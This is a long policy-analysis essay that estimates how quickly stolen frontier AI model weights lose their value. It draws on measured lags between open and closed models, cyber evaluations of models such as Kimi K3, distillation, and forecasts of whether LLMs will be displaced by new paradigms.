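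Other new designs would make theft harder. Analog computers represent numbers with physical quantities such as voltages, instead of strings of ones and zeros. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes renewed interest in these machines, partly because they could run AI on much less energy. If a network learned on such hardware, its weights might depend on the quirks of one device. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton named this "mortal computation" in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

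A thief who copied those values would gain little, and controls on copying would lose most of their purpose. Guards and tamper-proof casings would matter more, because the thief would have to take the machine. A rival could still try to distil the system from its answers.

A system that kept learning while in use would drift away from the version that evaluators approved, a testing problem described in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The drift would also affect theft, because a stolen copy would miss everything the original learned afterwards. This would raise the fade rate unless the thief had enough users and chips for the copy to keep learning too. The developer would have to protect a model that changed daily, and perhaps many separate versions of it, one for each large customer.

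Specialists disagree about which defences are practical even without a new paradigm. Thiergart and colleagues base their design on a network with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It planned to finish the first phase of that research before reaching a firmer view.

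### Acting on a mixed belief

Few people are certain of either continuity or displacement. Someone who is unsure should calculate the value of protection under each forecast and then average the results, weighted by each forecast's probability. Averaging the rates first and applying the formula once gives the wrong answer.

In the slow case with r = 0, the effective life is 5.0 years under continuity and 1.4 years under displacement at λ = 0.5. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should average the lives, which gives 3.2 years. Averaging the rates instead would give λ = 0.25 and an effective life of 2.2 years, nearly a third too low.

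*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman 1998) makes the general point about interest rates. When nobody knows which rate will apply, one should average the factors by which the possible rates shrink a future sum, rather than the rates themselves. The scenario with the lowest rate then counts for more over time, because the factors for the higher rates shrink to almost nothing. Weitzman was thinking of climate policy over centuries, but a rate of 2 a year produces the same effect within two or three years.

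Uncertainty about the fade rate has a strong effect on effective life. Someone who gives even odds to fast and slow fading, and assumes no displacement, should use an effective life of 2.75 years. Averaging the two fade rates would instead give 0.91 years. Slow fading accounts for about 90% of the 2.75 years, so someone who thinks a model will probably be stale within months, but isn't sure, should still protect it mainly in case it stays useful for longer.

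Uncertainty about carry-over is simpler to handle, because V rises linearly with r. Someone who thinks r = 0.5 and r = 1.5 are equally likely can use the average, 1, at which displacement doesn't change the value of protection. This doesn't work if carry-over and arrival time are linked, for example if a new paradigm that arrives soon is also more likely to be one that today's models helped build.

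These averages also show how much a change in the paradigm forecast affects the value of security. In the slow case with r = 0, raising the probability of displacement from 50% to 60% shortens the effective life from 3.2 to 2.9 years, or 11%. In the earlier example, where extra security halves a 20% chance of theft and h is $1 billion a year, this increase lowers the value of that security by about $36 million. With fast fading, the same increase lowers it by about $1 million. In the slow case, the loss is half as large if half of the advantage carries over, and if r = 1.5 the value rises by $18 million.

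Someone unsure about both questions could give even odds to fast and slow fading and, independently, to continuity and displacement. With r = 0, the average effective life across the four combinations is 1.8 years. Moving ten percentage points of probability from continuity to displacement lowers this average by 10%, while moving ten from slow fading to fast lowers it by 15%.

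## How fast frontier models are matched and replaced

How quickly a stolen model becomes outdated depends partly on which measure is used. Two measures start when a developer finishes a frontier model. The first is the time until a developer releases a better model. The second, called the lag, is the time until anyone can download a model as good as the original.

Better models now arrive more often. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, when AI agents became reliable enough for everyday work. The average was 120 days in the period before that, when reasoning models were new, and 213 days in the years of the first chatbots.

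A stolen model loses its value sooner for a thief who needs the best model available. A laboratory, for instance, gains nothing more from its stolen copy once it can rent a better model, provided the developer is willing to sell to it. But a newer closed model makes little difference to a criminal gang, because the developer would block what the gang wants to do. The gang's advantage ends when a free model can do the same things.

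How long a stolen model gives an advantage over another government depends on which models that government uses. The advantage lasts only weeks if the government buys the newest American models, but if it relies on free models, the advantage shrinks only as fast as those improve.

### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than it. On average, that date was four months earlier.

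The rule is lenient toward open models. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as little as 5% of those runs. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported a lag of about three months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise from three months to four could be noise. The lag also varied widely between models. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for seven weeks in 2024.

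The newest figure for the lag between closed and open models comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, so an estimate made just after a big open release will look short.

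Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by a different method. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

Government testers have found longer lags. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics, software engineering and hacking. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result. It used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as good as models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

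The two sets of results differ because they come from different tests. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Other benchmarks follow the same pattern. Across 17 of them, open models trail by roughly eight to ten months where the questions are private and by four to six months where they are public. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers often send the questions to outside hosting companies rather than to a Chinese developer, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is.

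### The lag in hacking

The lag matters a good deal for hacking, because criminals can use a free model as soon as it is good enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack against a company's network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had earlier measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

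CAISI also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking and about six months overall. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, about six months behind.

AISI regards its long simulations as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. But the simulations are closer to a real attack, which requires many steps in a row. A criminal who wants a model that can break into a company unaided may therefore have to wait longer for a free one than the short tasks suggest.

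### Kimi K3

In July 2026 some commentators thought the lag had almost vanished. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by blind votes. On Arena's general text leaderboard, K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, saying the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

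Moonshot's own announcement conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also cautioned that K3 had been available for only hours, and that early scores might overstate its reliability on real work. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model had to be at least three months behind, because it was clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. He judged the lag to be at least four months and more probably six.

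On 23 July AISI and CAISI published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

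The testers also gave K3 the simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so K3's success shows only that it can break into small, poorly protected systems once someone has given it a way in.

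This assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. The assessment is still good evidence against a lag of weeks in hacking. The lag is less clear for other work. Raschka estimates that K3 was 95 days behind on the day its weights were released. K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, although they prefer Fable for their own daily work.

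### Why the estimates differ

How far a model appears to lag its rivals depends on the benchmark. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but far behind on ExploitBench, by 54.4% to 78.0%.

Estimates differ even on how long it took to match past models. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. By Raschka's index, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, which is exactly the time since o1-preview's release. Cloutier and colleagues used other tests and found that DeepSeek did not catch up until it updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

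Developers also tune their models to public tests. They rarely need to train on the actual questions, because they can build thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch thinks open developers do this more than closed ones, and cites this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. Scores also depend on how a developer runs the tests. Moonshot ran all of K3's tests at maximum effort, which takes more computing than many users would pay for.

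Finally, the comparisons leave out models that developers have trained but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.

For theft, this omission matters more than the choice of benchmark. The published lags start when a closed model is released to the public, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. If release comes 114 days later, a four-month lag becomes nearly eight months for a thief who takes the weights immediately, and an eight-month lag becomes nearly twelve. A thief who breaks in six months after release may gain nothing.

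All these figures also describe gaps that open models have already closed. AISI warns that its results up to February 2026 don't predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Cheaper copies and a moving frontier

Free models keep catching up with old frontier models, yet frontier developers stay ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how both can happen. When researchers find a way to train models with less computing power, more people can afford to build a model of a given ability, which the paper calls the access effect. The same discovery also lets a company with a huge data centre build a better model than before, which it calls the performance effect. The companies with the most computing power therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and others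 reach them later at lower cost.

The access effect shortens the useful life of a stolen model for absolute uses such as hacking. For relative uses, the performance effect keeps raising the standard the thief has to beat.

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. This decline may not continue. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla had recorded.

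An open model is often cheaper to run than the closed model it matches. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. These are list prices, which include the developer's profit, so a thief running stolen weights on its own chips would have different costs. But a gang that has to rent chips may prefer the free model even if it is slightly less capable.

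Epoch AI found that small models take a year or less to match the frontier, so an attacker with only a home computer would wait about that long for a comparable model they could run. They couldn't have run the stolen frontier model on that computer, so protecting its weights only prevents what they could have done with rented computers or bought from a better-equipped thief.

Competitors catch up at an uneven pace. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new training method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues believe began the period of reliable agents. They think the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but this estimate is based on only three cycles and depends on which models they choose to mark the start and end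 of each one.

If this account of the cycle is right, a model is most worth stealing just after a jump. The jumps so far have come from new training recipes within deep learning, the smallest kind of paradigm change. Each one temporarily widened the frontier developers' lead, including over free copies of older models.

### Distillation in place of theft

Some of this catching up may come from distillation, which can give a rival part of what it would gain by stealing the weights. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through millions of exchanges, according to Axios. US security agencies made a similar charge in September. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond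 to a request for comment.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helped. Mowshowitz thinks it clearly contributed to K3, probably through Fable's answers, but was far from the whole explanation. K3 was also the largest open model yet, and Moonshot said changes to its design and training made it use computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor.

Mowshowitz also quotes a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the quality of K3's pre-training about eight months behind the frontier. Its post-training was closer, partly because of distillation. If K3 was six months behind overall and would have been eight months behind without distillation, then distillation saved Moonshot about two months. Both inputs are guesses, so this figure gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

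Distillation is a poor substitute for theft in two cases. A rival can't distil a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, and it can learn little from a model's answers on subjects the model refuses to help with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results at building exploits, because if Moonshot learned from Fable, which refuses to write attacks, K3 would have had fewer examples to learn from. But open models may just be worse at complex reasoning, which would also explain the scores. If distillation is the reason, it passes on ordinary abilities faster than dangerous ones, while stealing the weights passes on both at once.

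The lag therefore depends partly on protection. Suppose closed developers stopped all distillation and the lag rose from six months to eight. Stolen weights would then keep their advantage for a third longer, so there would be more reason to steal them and to guard them. A company that blocks copying through its public service should expect more attempts to steal the weights.

A theft can also shorten the lag for everybody else. A thief who holds the weights can generate as many training examples as their chips allow, because the developer has no account to close and the thief can train away any refusals. If the thief then publishes a model trained on those examples, the developer loses its lead over all its competitors, even if the stolen file never becomes public.

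### From lags to a fade rate

The formula for the value of protection uses a yearly rate, so these lags have to be converted. If a stolen model keeps its full advantage until a free model matches it and then loses all of it, its effective life equals the lag, and the constant fade rate that gives the same total is 1 divided by the lag in years. The last column of the table shows how much of protection's value displacement would remove at that fade rate, if it arrives at λ = 0.5 and nothing carries over.

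| Time from theft to a free equal | Fade rate (δ) | Value lost to displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 14% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 20% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 25% |
| 12 months | 1.0 | 33% |

If a model is stolen on the day of its release, open models match it in about four months, based on Epoch's average lag. The lag is eight months based on CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4, or on Epoch's average plus a release delay like the one assumed for Mythos. Adding the same delay to CAISI's figure gives twelve months. A plausible range for δ is therefore about 1 to 3, with the fast case of δ = 2 near the middle. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because open models narrow the gap before they close it. If the advantage declined in a straight line to zero over the lag, δ would be twice as high.

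This range fits cases where the thief would otherwise use a free model, which include most cybercrime, illegal sales of an unrestricted model, and theft by a government that has no strong model of its own and can't buy one. Slow fading at 0.2 would be right only if free models took about five years to catch up, and no measured lag comes close to that.

A thief who must have the best model available faces a much higher fade rate. If a better model appears every 51 days, δ is about 7, and a forecast of displacement hardly matters. The range only partly fits research, because research gains can outlast the stolen model's lead, while the fade rate covers only the help the model itself still gives.

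Nobody has a reliable figure for how far open models trail the frontier in their ability to help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz complains that open models don't get standard testing for biological risk. On GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgment in computational biology, K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5, which no earlier open model had come close to doing. But Fable refused most of the questions and nobody had tested Mythos, so the result doesn't show how far K3 was behind the frontier. GeneBench-Pro also tests research judgment rather than whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

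The range also assumes that developers keep publishing strong models, and at present the strongest come from China. On 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the lag would soon be closer to Ergo's, and δ would fall from about 4 to about 2 on that index. If American companies stopped as well, the free models already on the internet would not improve. A stolen model could then keep its advantage for years, and the forecast of a new paradigm would matter much more to anyone deciding how well to guard a model.

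## Will scaled-up deep learning continue or be displaced?

A stolen frontier model becomes outdated within about a year if free models keep improving, but that estimate depends on AI continuing to develop as it has. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether it will. They argue mostly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. The usual question is whether LLMs can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The narrower question for someone guarding weights is how soon a different kind of system will overtake LLMs at the work a thief would want them for.

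### The case for continuity

LLMs still get better when developers give them more computing power, and this is the best reason to expect continuity. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that new paradigms have caught on when an older method stopped turning extra computing power into better results. He thinks that while LLMs keep improving with more computing power, the leading laboratories don't need an alternative and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume at about the old pace.

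Alexander was writing against people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He forecasts that the trend will continue, whether or not LLMs continue it. Someone who stole an LLM's weights would need LLMs themselves to continue it. A switch to a new kind of system might barely affect the economy, but it would leave the thief with the weights of an older kind. The companies with the largest data centres would probably train the new systems, and would then have new weights to protect.

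Events in 2026 strengthen the case that scaled-up deep learning will continue. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An earlier AI result had proved the weaker claim that certain numbers the hypothesis places on a line lie within 3/8 of it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected it in 2035.

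A miss of nine years is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure where the ceiling for LLMs lies. But a computer can check a proof, and most work can't be checked that way. Yudkowsky himself expects the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, thinks the result shows less. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that Claude needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and could not have done it alone.

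The disagreement matters less for protecting weights than it seems, because a model that proves famous theorems only with an expert's help is still well worth stealing for a state that has experts.

### Another architecture within deep learning

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for helping create deep learning, thinks LLMs are the wrong design. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), reports a speech he gave in Seoul in October. He said the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that learn how the physical world works and predict the results of actions they might take. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He concluded that language is easy for machines compared with the physical world, where far less is predictable.

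LeCun has a stake in this forecast. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion in first-round funding for AMI, a company that builds world models.

LeCun also says that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. Two of the main reasons to steal a frontier model are hacking and AI research, which consist largely of programming. So world models could become the dominant approach for robots and cars while a stolen LLM kept its full value to a hacker. To displace LLMs in hacking, world models would also have to overtake them at writing code, and the example of the teenage driver gives no reason to expect that soon.

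In remarks to students, which Dubach quotes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet that researchers would find another architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". LSTMs are the word-by-word networks that many language systems used before the transformer. Altman was answering a question about undervalued areas of research, and he said that AI models might now be clever enough to help find the new design. He didn't say when it would arrive or that scaling had stopped working. Marcus therefore reads a lot into the remarks when he treats them, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

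If LeCun or Altman is right, the weights worth protecting will come from a new kind of model. That model will still be a large network that is expensive to train, and a thief will still be able to copy its weights. But the most valuable weights in the world could then belong to a start-up like AMI, which doesn't have the years of security work that Anthropic or OpenAI has done.

### A break with deep learning

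Marcus goes further than LeCun. According to Alexander, he expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. The usual candidate is symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. The Riemann proof gives this view some support, because a neural network found the proof and Lean, a program built on explicit logical rules, checked it. But Lean is free to download, so the weights are still the scarce part of such a hybrid, and a thief would still want them. That would change only if the symbolic part handled so much of the task that any ordinary network could handle the rest.

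Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safer, expects the sharpest break from today's deep learning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues from the human cortex, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm repeated many times. He thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He infers that there is a far more powerful way of learning that nobody has found yet.

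He thinks LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human writing. This produces impressive abilities quickly, but it is unclear how to get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching human level that way is hard, but he thinks going past it would then take little extra work.

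He guesses that a system as capable and fast as a person would need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training, and a thousandth of the computing power used to train LLMs in 2022. In practice, he imagines researchers using about ten data-centre chips and finishing a training run in a couple of weeks. Once such a system did anything impressive, he thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects all this in "probably 5 to 25 years", but adds that nobody knows.

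Byrnes calls his view unpopular, and commenters on his post raised some good objections. Ryan Greenblatt argued that weaker and less efficient versions of the new system would come first, and that developers would combine them with LLMs. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also noted that Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill. Another reader argued that evolution can only build a brain through small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate discoveries. A third pointed out that several rivals to the transformer have matched it but not greatly surpassed it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale.

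Byrnes replied that a brain-like system with parts missing would do nothing LLMs couldn't already do, so nobody would take much notice until it was nearly complete. This makes his forecast hard to test, because he predicts a lack of visible progress, which is also what we would see if he were wrong.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to answer people who say that somebody would already have found a better paradigm if one existed. A million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof either, he wrote, so perhaps both problems were just hard. The comparison still supports his point, because the hypothesis went unproved for 167 years and then was proved without much warning. But he also expected LLMs to help find the next paradigm only as a search engine or a programming library would. Claude's part in the proof makes that harder to believe, even allowing for Alpöge's guidance.

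If Byrnes is right about the next AI paradigm, protecting model weights will hardly matter. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a system of the new kind, so stealing its weights would save a thief perhaps two weeks of computing. The algorithm would be more valuable than the weights, and he thinks researchers are already publishing the steps towards it. The weights would matter again if one group found the algorithm and kept it secret, because a thief could then run the system without knowing how to train one.

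Even so, his forecast barely reduces the value of guarding today's weights. He doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, and by then free models will almost certainly have overtaken any model a thief could steal now. The forecast matters more for security that takes years to build. A government planning how to protect model weights in 2040 should ask whether they will be worth protecting by then.

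### A rule of thumb for the rate

None of these arguments supplies a yearly rate. Alexander gets one from Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on lasting. If a paradigm is a years old, the chance that it survives at least t more years is

a / (a + t)

The formula follows from assuming that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts at least t more years only if that share is a/(a + t) or less, which has probability a/(a + t).

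Alexander dates LLMs from the transformer in 2017, which makes them nine years old. Their chance of lasting three more years is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance of an equally large advance in that time. The chance rises to 50% within nine years. He dates modern deep learning from 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within a little over five years and a 50% chance within sixteen.

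To use this chance in the formula for the value of protection, we convert it to a constant annual displacement rate. Setting e^(−3λ) equal to 0.75 gives λ = 0.096, or about 0.1 a year, for an advance as large as LLMs. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for one as large as deep learning. Under Lindy's law, the rate actually falls as the paradigm ages. For LLMs it starts at 0.11 and drops to 0.06 after nine years. Treating the rate as constant makes little difference for a stolen model that becomes outdated within a year.

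The rule is still weak evidence, because the only fact about AI it uses is one start date, and the answer depends heavily on which date is chosen. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, and the reasoning models of 2024. The 25% point is about 20 years away if we count from 1967 (a rate of 0.015 per year) and eight months away if we count from 2024 (0.43 per year). The estimate therefore depends mostly on what counts as the same paradigm, which Lindy's law can't determine.

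2026 is also not a random moment. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will increasingly do research. But he also argues that laboratories won't pursue alternatives while scaling still works, which should delay a paradigm change, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The rule also dates the discovery of a new paradigm, whereas λ measures when the new systems overtake the old. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. Even so, a new design would probably need a year or two of testing and training before it beat the best LLMs, and a stolen model loses most of its advantage in that time.

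### Surveys, wagers and personal estimates

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers had worked on since summer 2024, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed other researchers, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the sample as 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America. Only 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

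The survey question behind the 76% set no date and named no rival to LLMs, so it can't be used to estimate a displacement rate, though people often cite it as a forecast that LLMs will be replaced. A respondent could believe both that LLMs will never reach AGI and that nothing will beat them for twenty years. Responses to another question come closer to a forecast of what would replace LLMs. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, which is nearer to Marcus's view than to LeCun's.

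The number of people behind these percentages is also uncertain. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and AAAI (2025) warns of the resulting bias in its chapter on robots and other embodied AI, a theme only 31% of them chose. They all answered before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and some may have changed their minds since.

The computer scientists Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Two forecasting sites host versions of the question. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, traders using play money put the probability at 64% in April 2026, up from 56% the previous August. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), the forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90%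 in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, when 19 people had forecast.

The 98% corresponds to a yearly rate λ of about 0.02 and the 64% to about 0.6, so two groups looking at the same bet differ thirtyfold. Some of this difference must come from thin trading, and some from the ambiguity of the word "like". One Manifold user asked how the bet would treat hybrids that mix transformer layers with other kinds. Another bet against transformers but sold after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better ways of training with rewards.

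Other markets forecast further into the future. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* gave 63% to a transformer-like design, but very few people had traded on it and its creator alone decides the answer. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* fell from 51% to 44% in three weeks, although nothing obvious had happened to transformers in that time.

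Greenblatt gave a more careful estimate in his reply to Byrnes. He put a 65% chance on LLMs having "basically scaled" to AGI, or at least to the full automation of AI research, and having been the key paradigm, if AGI arrives before 2035. He counted further training with rewards as part of scaling LLMs. He couldn't easily imagine moving above 90% or below 30%. His figure for superintelligence was about 30%, and he was even less confident in it. He gave about 3% to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

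Greenblatt wrote this in June 2025, the same month he published *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), a longer argument about the returns to computing power. Other close observers disagree. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis put the chance that LLMs become a transformative technology at about 20%.

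The survey, the wager and Greenblatt's estimate are compatible. Scaling may well fail to reach AGI, transformers may still lead on 1 January 2027, and if AGI comes before 2035, LLMs may be the most likely route to it. The wager is closest to what a security planner needs because it concerns which systems will be best on a given date, but that date is less than a month away.

### How the transformer is changing

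The designs of recent open models show whether architectures change gradually or all at once. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July 2026, is a good test because the company described its main changes. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, it has 2.8 trillion weights, divided into 896 groups called experts. It uses only 16 experts for each piece of text, which greatly reduces computation. The 2017 transformer had no experts, but Dubach reports that more than 60% of frontier models released in 2025 used them.

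The attention mechanism has changed more. In the original design, the model compares each new word with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in long texts. Three out of every four attention layers in K3 instead keep a fixed-size memory and update it with each new word, overwriting old information when necessary. This is close to the running summary that language systems kept before the transformer. Moonshot had tried the method in an experimental model in 2025, where it cut memory use by up to 75% and made text generation up to six times as fast on very long inputs.

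K3 also changes how information passes between layers. A standard transformer adds the output of every layer to a running total with equal weight, whereas K3 learns which earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature needed 20% less training compute to match the performance of a standard one.

Whether K3 is still a transformer depends on the definition. It would qualify under the Manifold market on the first AGI, which counts this more efficient form of attention. A stricter definition would require the attention used in 2017, three quarters of which K3 has replaced. Moonshot changed one part at a time and tried the main replacements on smaller models first. The resulting model was better than its predecessor but didn't make other LLMs obsolete. Other developers have also built hybrids, such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next.

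Much of this work aims to make models cheaper to run. Dubach estimates that OpenAI spent $2.3 billion running its models in 2024, about 15 times what it spent training GPT-4.5.

For weights, gradual change of this kind should be counted in the fade rate. Each new flagship model has new weights regardless of its design, and the measured lags already include the effect of any design changes. Also treating every new attention layer as a step towards displacement would count the same loss twice.

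The evidence is incomplete because closed developers rarely publish their designs and may have changed them more than Moonshot has. Gradual change can also come before an abrupt one. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for about three years when "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) showed that a model could work without recurrence.

### A range for each size of change

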